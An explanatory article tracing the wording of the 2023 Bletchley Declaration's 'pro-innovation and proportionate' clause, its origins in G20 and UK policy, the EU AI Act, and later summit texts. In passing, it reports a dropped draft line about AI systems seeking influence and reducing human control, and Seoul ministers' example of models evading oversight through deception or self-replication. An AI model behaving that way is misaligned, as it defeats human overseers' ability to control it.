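# "Pro-innovation and proportionate": the regulatory wording of the 2023 Bletchley Declaration

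## The sentence in the Bletchley Declaration

The Bletchley Declaration is a political statement on artificial intelligence (AI) that 28 countries and the European Union agreed to on 1 November 2023, the first day of the British government's two-day AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. One sentence, referred to here as the Bletchley clause, deals with how countries should govern AI in general. In it, the signatories commend an approach that is "pro-innovation and proportionate".

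The summit was the first of its kind. About 150 people from governments, companies, universities and civil society groups attended, according to the UK government's *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023). The UK government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023) ends with a list that includes the United States, China, India, Brazil, Kenya, Saudi Arabia, the EU and six EU member states. They are usually called "signatories", although the published text has no signatures, only a list of the "countries represented". New Zealand was missing because nobody represented it at the summit, as RNZ's *A.I safety commitment signed by 29 countries, NZ not present at summit* (2023) explained. It joined on 23 October 2024.

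Much of the Declaration concerns frontier AI. The signatories use this term chiefly for general-purpose models, which can do many kinds of task, that "match or exceed the capabilities present in today's most advanced models". They also include some narrow AI (systems for one kind of task) if it could do harm at that level. The Declaration sets no threshold for computing power or test scores, so what counts as frontier AI changes as models improve. The signatories worry about deliberate misuse and about "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent", meaning systems that do something other than what people wanted. They are especially concerned about cybersecurity and biotechnology, and they see a potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm".

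### Why it binds nobody

The Declaration creates no legal duties. In its *Written procedure to approve the negotiations and endorse the communiqué* (2023), the Council of the European Union put the EU's endorsement of the Declaration to member states under the heading "Approval of non-binding instruments". The Council did the same with the texts of the next summit, in Seoul, and its *Information to the Council and request for endorsement* (2024) records that the European Commission, the EU's executive, had confirmed their non-binding form.

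British practice also recognises non-binding instruments between states, which the UK Parliament's guide to procedure says "make political not legal commitments". The government need not tell Parliament about them, and the House of Commons has no established procedure for debating them. The guide adds that they can still be significant and that some involve money. A government that ignores one risks embarrassing itself and annoying its partners, but it does not face legal action.

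The Declaration's vocabulary fits its non-binding status. Whether an international text binds depends largely on what the states intended, and their choice of words is evidence of that. Jeremy Hill (2024), a treaty lawyer and consultant to the British foreign ministry, compared treaty language with its non-binding equivalents in a table for a workshop in Vienna. Treaties have articles in which states "agree", while non-binding texts have paragraphs in which they "accept", "approve" or "decide". The Declaration has no articles or date of entry into force, and it sets up no monitoring body. Its signatories affirm, welcome, recognise, note, encourage and resolve.

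### Reading the clause

The wording appears in the third of six sentences in the declaration's fifth paragraph. In the sentence before it, the signatories resolve to work together on "the broad range of risks posed by AI". They then "recognise that countries should consider the importance of" a particular way of governing AI: a "pro-innovation and proportionate governance and regulatory approach", one that "maximises the benefits and takes into account the risks".

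Three steps lie between signing the Declaration and acting on this sentence. First, the signatories "recognise" something, which means they accept that a statement is true. Elsewhere in the Declaration they use a firmer word, "resolve", four times, always about cooperation, research or dialogue between countries and never about regulating in a particular way at home. Second, they recognise that countries "should consider" something, and a government can consider a thing carefully and then decide against it. Third, countries should consider "the importance of" the approach, which is a step short of considering whether to adopt it.

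A government that discusses the importance of innovation complies with the letter of the clause, whether it then bans every large model or passes no law at all.

The sentence still endorses a pro-innovation and proportionate approach, though softly. Asking countries to consider the importance of such an approach assumes that it is important, and the signatories agreed to that wording in public. Anyone who wants to argue against heavy regulation can quote the sentence.

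In the second half of the sentence, the approach "maximises" benefits but only "takes into account" risks. A government can take a large risk into account and still accept it. The drafters could have written "minimises" or "manages" instead. If benefits and risks conflict, a literal reader would conclude that benefits should get more weight. How much "proportionate" corrects this depends on what it means, and the signatories define neither "proportionate" nor "pro-innovation".

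This imbalance is easy to lose in paraphrase. The law firm Pinsent Masons reported that signatories had agreed it is important to consider an approach that achieves "an appropriate balance between AI benefits and risks". The clause does not mention "balance", and "important to consider" is slightly stronger than the original "consider the importance of", though the paraphrase is a fair guess at what many of the governments wanted.

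The approach covers "governance" as well as regulation. Governance is the broader term and includes voluntary codes, technical standards and company policies along with law. Because the sentence uses both "governance" and "regulatory", it can accommodate countries that prefer guidance to statutes and countries that have statutes.

### The sentences around it

The next sentence makes the room for law more explicit. The approach "could include making, where appropriate, classifications and categorisations of risk", which countries may base on their own circumstances and "applicable legal frameworks". In November 2023 the EU was still negotiating its AI Act, which was built on such classifications. LexBlog's *The Bletchley Declaration Further Evidence of Global Legislative Focus on Artificial Intelligence* (2023) explains that the Act places heavier obligations on riskier uses. It also correctly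 notes that the signatories stopped short of proposing a similar system. But they did name risk classification as a possible part of a pro-innovation and proportionate approach, which makes it hard to argue that the clause was aimed against the AI Act.

References to "countries" in the Declaration include international organisations acting within their powers, according to a note at the end. The EU is the only such organisation on the list, so the advice about what countries should consider is addressed to it too.

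After the classifications, the signatories "note the relevance of cooperation" on softer tools such as common principles and codes of conduct. "With regard to the specific risks" of frontier AI, they "resolve to intensify and sustain" their cooperation in order to "identify, understand and as appropriate act". This sentence is stronger than the "pro-innovation and proportionate" clause, although "as appropriate" leaves the signatories room not to act. Its verb is "resolve", its subject is "we" instead of "countries", and it mentions action but not innovation.

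The agenda near the end of the declaration goes a little further. For frontier AI, the signatories plan on "building respective risk-based policies across our countries to ensure safety". "Respective" means that each country builds its own policies, and the signatories add that their approaches may differ. The policies include more transparency from companies, ways to measure and test models, and expertise inside government, all of which a country could pursue through legislation or voluntary arrangements.

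So the clause concerns AI in general, while frontier AI has separate, firmer wording. Neither passage requires or forbids binding rules (legal duties that an authority can enforce with penalties), and people at the summit seem to have understood this. According to the chair's summary by the UK government, "multiple participants" suggested that the companies' voluntary commitments would eventually need a legal or regulatory footing. Some raised the idea that developers should in certain circumstances have to prove a model safe before deploying it. The summary lists these as matters for later summits and does not name the speakers, who may have come from companies or civil society as well as governments. Still, the British hosts evidently saw no conflict between such proposals and the text agreed the day before. A week after the summit, as LexBlog reported, the British technology minister Michelle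 Donelan rejected calls for AI-specific legislation in the UK, while the EU continued with its AI Act. Both were consistent with the clause.

### An earlier version, and what is known of the drafting

Less than eight weeks earlier, on 9 September 2023, the leaders of the G20, a group of large economies, had adopted a declaration in New Delhi with a very similar sentence on AI.

| | G20, September 2023 | Bletchley, November 2023 |
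|---|---|---|
| Commitment | "Will pursue" | "recognise that countries should consider the importance of" |
| Approach | "a pro-innovation regulatory/governance approach" | "a pro-innovation and proportionate governance and regulatory approach" |
| Benefits and risks | "maximizes the benefits and takes into account the risks" | "maximises the benefits and takes into account the risks" |
| Subject | "the use of AI" | "AI" |

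The lopsided pair of verbs was already in the New Delhi declaration. The Bletchley Declaration added "proportionate" and made the commitment much weaker. It is implausible that the overlap is a coincidence, because another passage matches as well. Both declarations list the same concerns in the same order, from human rights through transparency and fairness to privacy and data protection. The leaders in New Delhi wrote that these "must be addressed". The signatories at Bletchley again used milder wording, welcoming "the recognition that" they need to be addressed.

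The G20 Research Group's *2023 G20 New Delhi Summit Final Compliance Report* (2024) lists fifteen of the 28 Bletchley countries, and the EU, as G20 members. These members, including China, France, Germany, the United States and Britain, had promised to "pursue" a pro-innovation approach before they came to Bletchley. The Bletchley clause was weaker than that promise. The other thirteen countries had made no such promise as G20 members, and the weaker wording may have been needed to bring them in, though nobody has said so publicly.

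The drafting itself is only partly visible. Milligan and Deutsch (2023), in *U.K. Prime Minister Rishi Sunak pushes countries to label AI*, reported for Bloomberg on a draft dated 16 October. Where their quotations overlap with the final text, most of the changes make it gentler:

- AI "must be designed" safely in the draft and "should be designed" safely in the final version.
- The "most dangerous capabilities" of models became their "most significant capabilities".
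- "Clear evaluation metrics" became "appropriate evaluation metrics".
- A passage about systems that "may seek to increase their own influence and reduce human control" disappeared.

One change went the other way, replacing "significant" harm with "serious" harm. The clause's cautious verbs therefore match how the negotiators treated the rest of the text.

Milligan and Deutsch also reported that the EU wanted any agreed approach to align with its own AI legislation. The sentence about risk classifications would have served that purpose well, but there is little evidence that the Commission was behind it. "Applicable legal frameworks" is stock diplomatic language, which the G20 leaders had used in New Delhi about data flows. The Bloomberg report does not mention the clause, so it does not show whether the clause was already in the draft of 16 October.

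Officials aimed to settle the wording by 25 October, and they seem to have done so. A register entry of that date for the Council of the European Union's *Commission's intention to coordinate the Member States’ positions* (2023) describes the attached document, which is restricted, as the "final version of the communiqué". Two days later the Council asked the member states for a yes-or-no vote, and its *End of written procedure* (2023) records that all of them had voted in favour by the afternoon of 30 October. The ministers who met at Bletchley Park on 1 November were almost certainly approving a finished text. Meyer (2023) wrote that day, in *The Bletchley Declaration is no game changer, but it’s a solid start*, that the declaration contained few firm commitments, as one might expect of a compromise between rivals with different legal systems.

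No public evidence shows who proposed the clause. Britain hosted the summit and sought the joint position, and the UK government had used the same two adjectives together in its March 2023 white paper on AI regulation. The most likely explanation is that British officials took the G20 sentence, added "proportionate" from their own policy, and then either softened the commitment themselves or accepted a softer one from someone else, but this is a guess based on comparing the texts. Proportionality is also a principle of EU law, so the added word could have come from the EU. The complete draft of 16 October would narrow the possibilities, but Bloomberg quoted only parts of it.

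## What the two adjectives mean and where they came from

British ministers were calling their plans for AI regulation "pro-innovation" two years before the Bletchley summit. In the UK government's *National AI Strategy* (2021), they said they would build "the most pro-innovation regulatory environment in the world" and promised "a pro-innovation regulatory and governance framework that protects the public". The second phrase is close to what the G20 leaders and then the Bletchley signatories wrote in 2023. By the time of the strategy, ministers had already used the word for their plans for digital technology in general.

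Government sources used "pro-innovation" in different ways. The promise in the strategy includes protection for the public. Chris Philp, a minister in the department responsible, was blunter, and techUK (2021), a trade association for technology companies, quoted him as saying that the government's position would keep "regulatory intervention to a minimum".

The two adjectives appeared together in July 2022 in the UK government's *Establishing a pro-innovation approach to regulating AI*. The first is in the title, and in the foreword the secretary of state called for a framework that is "proportionate, light-touch and forward-looking". The government also pledged in the paper to "continue to advocate internationally" for its approach. Britain belongs to the G20, so British diplomats may have brought the phrase to the New Delhi negotiations. If so, the Bletchley drafters were copying a sentence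 that was already partly British, though this too is a guess based on similar wording.

The UK government's white paper, *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation*, followed on 29 March 2023, about a year later than the strategy had promised. In the foreword, Michelle Donelan announced "a proportionate and pro-innovation regulatory framework" and no longer used the term "light-touch". She warned that a "heavy-handed and rigid approach" can stifle innovation, but argued that people will be slow to adopt a technology they do not trust. Companies had told the government that the lack of consistent rules across sectors was creating uncertainty, which could itself stifle innovation. So "pro-innovation" was partly an argument for regulating. The government cited product safety laws, which had encouraged companies to develop safer products.

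### Two meanings of "proportionate"

In paragraph 37 of the white paper, the UK government lists six characteristics that its regulatory regime should have and defines each in a line. Three of them matter here:

- **Pro-innovation** means "enabling rather than stifling responsible innovation".
- **Proportionate** means "avoiding unnecessary or disproportionate burdens", both on companies and on the regulators themselves.
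- **Trustworthy** means dealing with real risks and building the public's trust in AI, so that more people use it.

The first definition applies only to "responsible" innovation. A ban on a reckless product arguably wouldn't stifle that, so a supporter of strict rules could accept the definition. The second is partly circular, because it uses "disproportionate" to explain "proportionate". Neither mentions harm to the public, which the list covers under "trustworthy", a word missing from the Bletchley clause.

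Five paragraphs earlier, the government had used "proportionate" differently, promising an approach that would be "proportionate; balancing real risks against the opportunities and benefits that AI can generate". Similarly, it later asked for explanations of how an AI system works to be proportionate to the system's risks.

The two senses set different tests. In the burden sense of paragraph 37, a rule can fail only by being too heavy, so having no rule always passes because it burdens no one. In the balance sense of paragraph 32, a rule can also be too light. A government that left AI systems for medical diagnosis entirely unregulated would pass the first test and probably fail the second. The Bletchley signatories adopted the adjective without either definition, although the second half of their clause, on benefits and risks, fits the balance sense better.

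Even in the balance sense, "proportionate" does not automatically favour caution. The white paper's approach would let regulators consider the harm of *not* using AI, such as patients missing out on a useful medical tool. A risk that looks large by itself may look smaller when compared with that harm.

### An older duty on regulators

"Proportionate" had been part of British regulatory law since 2006. Under section 21 of the Legislative and Regulatory Reform Act 2006, the regulators it covers "must have regard to" the principles that their work should be "transparent, accountable, proportionate and consistent" and should target only cases that need action. According to the government's explanatory notes to the Act, the list came from the Better Regulation Commission, an official advisory body. In the Legal Services Act 2007, Parliament repeated these principles for the bodies that regulate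 lawyers.

Section 21 does not define the word, but its history suggests the burden sense. A paper on regulatory enforcement, published by the UK Parliament, links the 2006 Act to the Hampton Report, a review with a central aim of cutting regulatory burdens. However, section 21 only requires regulators to "have regard to" the principles, and any other legal requirement takes priority over them. If a statute requires a regulator to impose a costly safety check, the regulator must still do so.

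When British officials applied "proportionate" to AI policy, it was a stock term that regulators had used for seventeen years, and it would have sounded routine to a British civil servant. A diplomat from another country had no reason to know this history and may well have heard only the ordinary meaning, that the response should fit the problem.

### How the British approach was supposed to work

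The white paper's framework rests on five principles for AI in every sector:

1. safety, which includes security and reliable performance
2. transparency, which includes explaining how a system works where that is appropriate
3. fairness
4. accountability, so that it is clear who answers for a system
5. contestability and redress, meaning that people can challenge a harmful decision

The UK government issued these principles without putting them into law, and it did not plan to create a new AI regulator. Regulators for areas such as medicines, finance and data protection would use their existing powers to interpret the principles for their own fields and publish guidance. A central government team would monitor the results, look out for new risks and help the regulators coordinate.

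To show how this would work, the government made up a company, Good AI Recruitment Limited, that uses AI to shortlist job applicants. Such a system may discriminate against groups that employers have rarely hired. The equality and data protection regulators would work with others to issue joint guidance on what information the company should provide, how it could detect bias and how people could contest a decision. Equality and data protection law would still bind the company, but the new principles would give rejected applicants no new rights or routes to compensation.

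Donelan wrote that the government did not intend to legislate "initially", because legislating too early could place "undue burdens on businesses". This again reflects the sense of "proportionate" that concerns burdens. The government expected to add one statutory duty later, "when parliamentary time allows", requiring regulators to have "due regard" to the five principles. Some regulators had worried that without this duty they lacked a legal basis for considering the principles at all.

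The planned duty was modest and would have fallen on regulators, not AI companies. A regulator would have had to show that it had considered each principle, but could still have decided that its sector needed no action. The government also reserved the right to drop the duty if monitoring showed that the framework worked without it.

In 2023, many regulators had a statutory duty to consider whether they were being proportionate, but ministers had only asked them to apply the AI principles. This difference mattered most where AI created a risk that no existing law addressed, since much existing law already covers safety and fairness.

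### The EU AI Act as a test case

The EU's AI Act uses "proportionate" in the balance sense to support legislation, which makes it hard to argue that the word means "few binding rules". The aim given in *Recital 26*, a paragraph of the Act's explanatory preamble, is "a proportionate and effective set of binding rules", which lawmakers should fit to the "intensity and scope of the risks".

The Act sorts AI systems into four levels of risk, according to the European Commission's *AI Act* page. At the top level, it bans nine practices, including social scoring and emotion recognition in workplaces and schools. At the next level, it sets detailed requirements for high-risk uses such as credit scoring, exam marking and software that sorts job applications. Of the remaining systems, it imposes only transparency duties on some and no duties on most.

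Good AI Recruitment would therefore get guidance in Britain and binding requirements in the EU once the relevant part of the Act applies. Officials on both sides could call this proportionate. Both regimes also fit the Bletchley clause, because its signatories treated risk classification as optional.

The UK and EU regimes treat some cases more alike than their reputations suggest. The UK government wrote that it would not be proportionate to treat every use of AI in critical infrastructure as high risk, and gave the example of software that spots superficial scratches on machinery. But the EU's high-risk category for infrastructure covers safety components, whose failure could endanger people, so software that looks only for cosmetic scratches would probably fall outside it.

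Ebers (2024), in *Truly risk-based regulation of artificial intelligence*, disputed that the Act follows recital 26, arguing that the Act's separate category for general-purpose models is inconsistent with a real risk-based approach. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), an implementation timeline updated in October 2026, supports part of this argument, showing that the Act regulates AI systems by their risks but general-purpose models by their capabilities. Still, capability is a reasonable stand-in for risk when nobody yet knows what people will do with a model.

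### What the EU has delayed and trimmed

In 2026 the EU made the Act lighter through an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI. The European Parliament approved it on 16 June by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, and its press release, *AI Act* (2026), called the changes "simplification measures". The law appeared in the EU's official journal on 24 July and was due to enter into force three days later, according to *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026) by the law firm Cuatrecasas.

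The delay is the most important change. Duties for high-risk uses such as recruitment and credit scoring were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but will now apply from 2 December 2027. For high-risk AI in regulated products, the date was postponed by a year, to August 2028. The *Digital Omnibus on AI* (European Parliament and Council of the EU, 2026) attributes the delay to late technical standards and slow preparation by national authorities. According to the European Parliament, the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025, and the first standard came out only in October 2026.

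There is also a grace period for older systems. If a company put a type of high-risk system on the market before the cut-off date, it can keep selling that type without meeting the new requirements, as long as the design does not change significantly.

Other amendments reduced the duties themselves:

- Companies must now take measures to support their staff's understanding of AI. Previously they had to ensure a sufficient level of it.
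- Some systems escape the high-risk category because they pose no significant risk, even though they are used in a sensitive area. Providers must still register them, but with less information.
- All small and medium-sized companies may use a simplified quality management system, an option that the Act had reserved for the smallest firms.
- Most of the rules for AI in machinery move to the EU's separate machinery law, into which the Commission must write equivalent safety requirements.

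The lawmakers used "proportionate" in both senses, to justify a lighter duty and a new prohibition. They wanted the registration requirements "simplified and made more proportionate", which means less paperwork, and in the next sentence they promised a "better balance" that would not weaken protection. Elsewhere in the same law they added a ban on AI systems that make fake intimate images of real people or child sexual abuse material, and called the ban proportionate too. According to the Council of the EU's *Simplification of EU rules*, the stated purpose of the EU's wider simplification programme is long-term competitiveness. British ministers made much the same case under the name "pro-innovation".

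How much of the Act is left? Most of it, though an important part is not yet in operation. EUbusiness' *EU starts to enforce AI Act rules and transparency requirements* (2026) reported that the Commission and national authorities began enforcement on 2 August 2026. The main dates are now these:

| From | What applies |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | The first eight bans |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties for general-purpose models, at first without fines for their providers |
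| 2 August 2026 | Most other rules, including transparency duties; enforcement starts |
| 2 December 2026 | The ban on fake intimate images and child sexual abuse material; marking of AI-generated content by systems that were on the market before August |
| 2 December 2027 | Duties for high-risk uses, such as recruitment |
| 2 August 2028 | Duties for high-risk AI in regulated products |

Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, criticised the Omnibus as someone who finds the Act too strict. She called the changes "more cosmetic than real" and thought that Brussels had mainly gained time. She is right that the Act keeps its four levels of risk and its binding duties. But the sixteen-month delay matters to someone whose job application is rejected by a badly designed system in early 2027. Until December 2027, a recruitment company in the EU has none of the Act's high-risk duties,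 so its position is much closer to that of a British company than it appears from the two legal texts.

### An invented example

A made-up example illustrates what "proportionate" leaves open. Suppose a government is considering mandatory safety tests for large AI models. The tests would cost companies £20 million a year and guard against an accident that would cause £50 billion of damage. The yearly benefit is the damage multiplied by how much the tests cut the yearly probability of the accident. The tests break even if they cut it by 0.04 percentage points, because 0.04% of £50 billion is £20 million.

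The government could instead support a voluntary scheme that costs £5 million a year, but some companies might skip the tests or do them badly.

| Scheme | Cut in yearly probability (percentage points) | Yearly benefit | Yearly cost | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mandatory | 0.1 | £50m | £20m | £30m |
| Mandatory | 0.01 | £5m | £20m | −£15m |
| Voluntary | 0.08 | £40m | £5m | £35m |
| Voluntary | 0.04 | £20m | £5m | £15m |

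Mandatory testing passes the balance test comfortably if it cuts the probability by 0.1 points, but fails if the cut is 0.01 points. The two rows describe the same rule and differ only in the estimated cut.

The mandatory tests achieve 0.1 points. If the voluntary scheme achieves 0.08 points, it is the better choice, because making the tests mandatory would cost another £15 million and prevent only another £10 million of expected damage. A minister could then call the mandatory rule disproportionate in the burden sense, even though it is far better than doing nothing. If the voluntary scheme achieves only 0.04 points, the mandatory rule is better by £15 million. The two are equal if the voluntary scheme achieves 0.07 points.

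The cost of missed opportunities can change the answer again. If mandatory testing also delays useful products worth £40 million a year, its total cost rises to £60 million, and a cut of 0.1 points is no longer enough to justify it. But a government that especially wants to avoid rare disasters might reasonably pay more than the expected damage to prevent them.

Neither adjective provides the probability of an accident. Companies can add up their testing costs, but nobody can observe the frequency of an accident that has never happened, and experts' estimates could easily differ by a factor of ten. An official who has to defend a rule as proportionate therefore has a fairly reliable figure for its burden and a very uncertain one for its benefit. In practice this probably favours lighter rules, even when everyone involved uses "proportionate" to mean a balance between the two. British officials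 planned some help with estimating the benefit. The central team proposed in the white paper would keep a register of AI risks across the economy, which regulators could use in their own assessments.

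## What the later summit declarations kept and dropped

Neither "pro-innovation" nor "proportionate" appears in the declarations of the three AI summits that followed Bletchley, in Seoul, Paris and New Delhi. At each summit, governments still endorsed, in some form, policies that favour innovation. The Bletchley clause also paired benefits with risks. Leaders strengthened that pairing in Seoul, but the Paris signatories mentioned risks only once, and the word does not appear in the New Delhi text.

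| Text | Date | On innovation | On risk | Voluntary or binding measures | Who agreed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley | November 2023 | "pro-innovation and proportionate" approach | "takes into account the risks" | Risk classifications "where appropriate"; codes of conduct | US, UK and China |
| Seoul, leaders | May 2024 | "safe, innovative and inclusive AI ecosystems" | "address the broad range of risks" | Companies' safety commitments noted | US and UK, not China |
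| Seoul, ministers | May 2024 | "governance approaches that foster innovation" | "guard against the full spectrum of AI risks" | Governments' role in setting up frameworks for frontier AI | US and UK, not China |
| Paris | February 2025 | "Making innovation in AI thrive" | "risks of AI to information integrity" | Earlier "voluntary commitments" noted | China, not US or UK |
| New Delhi | February 2026 | "policy frameworks that enable innovation" | None; "security in AI systems" instead | "industry-led voluntary measures" | US, UK and China |

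Britain co-chaired the Seoul summit with South Korea and had a good opportunity to repeat its own phrase. India hosted the 2023 G20 summit, where leaders promised a "pro-innovation" approach, and later hosted the 2026 AI summit. Neither host got "pro-innovation" into the later text. Perhaps neither tried, and the exact wording may not have mattered much to them.

### Seoul: firmer on risk

The leaders of ten countries and the EU agreed on the first Seoul text on 21 May 2024. The *Seoul Declaration for safe, innovative and inclusive AI* (UK government, 2024) supports compatible national AI governance frameworks that are risk-based and aim to "maximize the benefits and address the broad range of risks". The aim of maximizing benefits is unchanged from Bletchley, but "address" is firmer than Bletchley's "takes into account", because addressing a risk means acting on it in some way.

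The leaders also "advocate for" frameworks, "including risk-based approaches", that foster safe, innovative and inclusive AI. At Bletchley, countries only had to consider the importance of an approach that "could include" risk classification.

The leaders dropped the word "proportionate" but kept something close to its balance sense in their risk-based approach, which sets stricter requirements where the danger is greater. The burden sense disappeared, and the only burden either Seoul declaration mentions is the one on employees, which ministers hope AI will reduce.

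The leaders now presented innovation as one of three "inter-related" goals, alongside safety and inclusivity. In an annex, they described safety as "a key element in furtherance of responsible AI innovation". This resembles the British white paper, in which "pro-innovation" meant enabling responsible innovation. But the leaders did not explain what a government should do when a safety measure slows down a useful product, which is when the wording would matter most.

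Ministers from 27 countries and an EU representative agreed on a longer statement the next day. The Australian government's *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024) includes its text, which has the closest equivalent to "pro-innovation" in any of the later declarations. The ministers recognise the importance of "governance approaches that foster innovation" to maximise AI's potential benefits.

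The same ministers went further than Bletchley on frontier AI. They accepted a role for governments in three tasks:

- setting up frameworks to manage the risks of frontier models in their own countries
- promoting credible external evaluations of models that could pose severe risks
- helping to identify thresholds, meaning the points at which a model's risks would be severe without suitable precautions.

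The ministers also gave examples of what might count as a severe risk. One was a model that could meaningfully help a non-state group make chemical or biological weapons. Another was a model that could evade human oversight, for instance by deceiving people or replicating itself without permission. The ministers hoped to develop proposals on thresholds before the next summit, in France.

At Bletchley, the signatories had planned "risk-based policies" for frontier AI with less detail than the Seoul ministers gave. The ministers still left themselves a lot of room, because a "framework" can be a voluntary code or a statute. In their passage on innovation, they did say that governance frameworks include "legal and institutional" ones, so they saw law as compatible with innovation. Their promise about frameworks covers only "commercially or publicly available" models, not models that a company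 uses only internally.

China did not agree to either Seoul text. Its absence may have made firmer language easier to negotiate, but the next summit showed that a smaller group does not guarantee a stronger text.

### Paris: a short paragraph on safety

France and India co-chaired the Paris summit in February 2025 and moved away from the focus of the earlier summits. The final text, reproduced in Digital Watch's *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025), lists six main priorities, including access to AI, jobs and the environment. The third is "Making innovation in AI thrive", which the signatories wanted to achieve by "enabling conditions for its development and avoiding market concentration".

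The Paris signatories added a concern about market concentration, the dominance of a few companies. In the British white paper, the main threat to innovation was heavy-handed regulation. Governments usually deal with market concentration through competition law, so a policy that favours innovation in the Paris sense could mean more intervention against the biggest AI companies.

One three-sentence paragraph covers safety. The signatories praise the Bletchley and Seoul summits and "note the voluntary commitments launched there". They promise to keep addressing the risks to "information integrity" (roughly, the reliability of the information people see) and to continue work on transparency. "Safe" also appears in lists of desirable qualities. Frontier AI and the Seoul plan for thresholds do not appear.

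Negotiators had settled these passages before the summit began. The version in the Council of the European Union's *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025), dated 7 February, already has the same wording on innovation and safety.

### Why the US and Britain did not sign

The American government did not give its reasons, according to the Law Gazette. The best evidence of them is Vice President JD Vance's speech at the summit. In *JD Vance’s full speech on AI and the EU*, he said he had come to talk about "AI opportunity" and not AI safety. He warned that "excessive regulation" could "kill a transformative industry just as it's taking off", and CIO Dive also quoted him as wanting a "deregulatory flavor" in the summit's conversations.

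Vance wanted international rules that would foster AI technology rather than strangle it, The Journal reported. French President Emmanuel Macron replied, in effect, that there was no conflict between regulating AI and fostering it: "We need these rules for AI to move forward." DW reported that he too favoured cutting red tape.

Vance's speech explains the American attitude better than it explains the refusal to sign. The Paris Statement contained no new rules for companies, and it was milder on risk than the Seoul texts, which the previous US administration had accepted. Vance's complaint applies much better to the EU's AI Act. Another possible reason is the statement's wording. LBC's *UK appears not to have signed leaders’ declaration at AI summit* (2025) mentions reports that the Americans objected to the language, said to include "sustainable and inclusive AI".

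Britain, by then under a Labour government, gave two reasons. The science minister, Lord Vallance, said in a written answer published in Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025) that the government "agreed with much of" the declaration but felt that it lacked "practical clarity on global governance" and did not sufficiently address "harder questions around national security".

Judging by its stated reasons, Britain did not refuse to sign in order to defend the "pro-innovation and proportionate" formula. Both objections were about things missing from the declaration, and a government defending light regulation would be unlikely to complain that the text was too vague about global governance.

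A Downing Street spokesman said that the AI communique the UK did not sign "did not reflect the UK's policy positions on opportunity and security", according to LBC's *UK did not sign AI communique over ‘opportunity and security’ concerns*. "Opportunity" could mean that the government wanted more emphasis on growth, but the spokesman did not elaborate. He denied that the decision not to sign was about the US.

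In the BBC's *UK and US refuse to sign international AI declaration*, Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research body, found it "difficult to pinpoint" what the UK government disagreed with. UKAI, a trade body for AI businesses, cautiously welcomed the decision not to sign, partly because it kept open the chance to work closely with American partners.

According to Parallel Parliament's *AI* (2025), Baroness Kramer, a Liberal Democrat peer, asked in April which words the government had wanted to remove, and Vallance offered to write to her with the details. In July another minister, Baroness Twycross (2025), repeated the two reasons almost word for word in a letter answering a different peer. She added that the government's planned AI legislation would "incentivise innovation" and "minimise burden on businesses". These phrases restate Bletchley's "pro-innovation" and "proportionate",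 with the latter in the sense of limiting burdens. So the government still held the ideas behind the formula, but it did not give them as grounds for refusing to sign in Paris.

### New Delhi: voluntary ten times over

The US, Britain, China and more than eighty other countries and international organisations endorsed the declaration of the New Delhi summit in February 2026. *AI Impact Summit Declaration, New Delhi* (Embassy of India, Belgrade, 2026) has one passage on how to govern AI. In it, the participants recognise the importance of security, "industry-led voluntary measures", technical solutions and "appropriate policy frameworks that enable innovation while promoting the public interest".

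This wording keeps the substance of the Bletchley clause but changes the vocabulary. "Enable innovation" is close to the white paper's definition of "pro-innovation", except that the innovation no longer has to be "responsible". "Appropriate" replaces "proportionate" and is even vaguer. Innovation is balanced against the public interest instead of the risks, and a government could read almost anything into "the public interest".

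The preference for voluntary measures is much clearer in the New Delhi text than in those from earlier summits. The word "voluntary" does not appear in the Seoul texts and appears once in the Paris Statement. It appears ten times in New Delhi's much longer list of initiatives, including three times in the phrase "voluntary and non-binding". Most of these uses describe particular products of the summit, such as a charter on access to AI resources and a platform for sharing safety tools and benchmarks. They do not prevent any country from passing a law, and "policy frameworks" could include statutes. Still, a government seeking international support for binding rules would find more in the Seoul ministers' statement.

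Nolan (2026), in *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration*, reported that leading developers made separate promises in New Delhi to publish anonymised information on how people use their systems and to test models better in underrepresented languages. The computer scientist Stuart Russell thought it a good sign that there were any commitments at all, and hoped they would lead to binding agreements. Mark Brakel of the Future of Life Institute, a group that campaigns on AI risks, said that people in the corridors had discussed risks ranging from child safety to loss of control "with greater urgency than ever", but that none of this had reached the official outcome. The declaration does not contain the words "safety" or "frontier", which supports his criticism.

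The declaration's wording helps explain why the US endorsed it. It does not call for centralised oversight of AI, which Michael Kratsios, the White House science and technology director, rejected in his summit speech. It also omits the words "sustainable" and "inclusive", to which the US had reportedly objected in Paris.

Britain's endorsement of the New Delhi declaration is harder to reconcile with its stated reasons for refusing to sign the Paris one in 2025. The New Delhi text is no clearer about global governance, and it does not mention national security. Perhaps British ministers had lowered their standards for summit declarations, or the reasons they gave in Paris were incomplete. Either way, the 2025 refusal is weak evidence of what Britain wants such declarations to contain.

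### Where the two words went

"Pro-innovation" survived in the White House's *Memorandum of Understanding* on a "Technology Prosperity Deal", which the US and Britain signed on 18 September 2025. The term appears three times. The two governments praise each other's "pro-innovation legal and regulatory regimes" in the preamble, intend to collaborate on "advancing pro-innovation AI policy frameworks" in the part on AI, and want "responsible, pro-innovation policy and regulation" for fusion energy.

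"Proportionate" is missing, and the AI part does not mention risks. It does include cooperation between the two countries' AI testing institutes on understanding the most advanced models. But it puts pro-innovation frameworks in the same item as the adoption of American and British technology, just before an item on exports. In this context, "pro-innovation" sounds more like industrial policy than it did in the white paper, where it appeared beside "trustworthy".

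The memorandum creates no legal obligations, and either government can leave it. Lawyers quoted in Pinsent Masons' *US-UK deal envisages policy to support AI adoption* still thought it could shape how British law and regulation develop. That is possible, because a British minister who proposed strict AI rules would have to explain to the US government why they were still pro-innovation.

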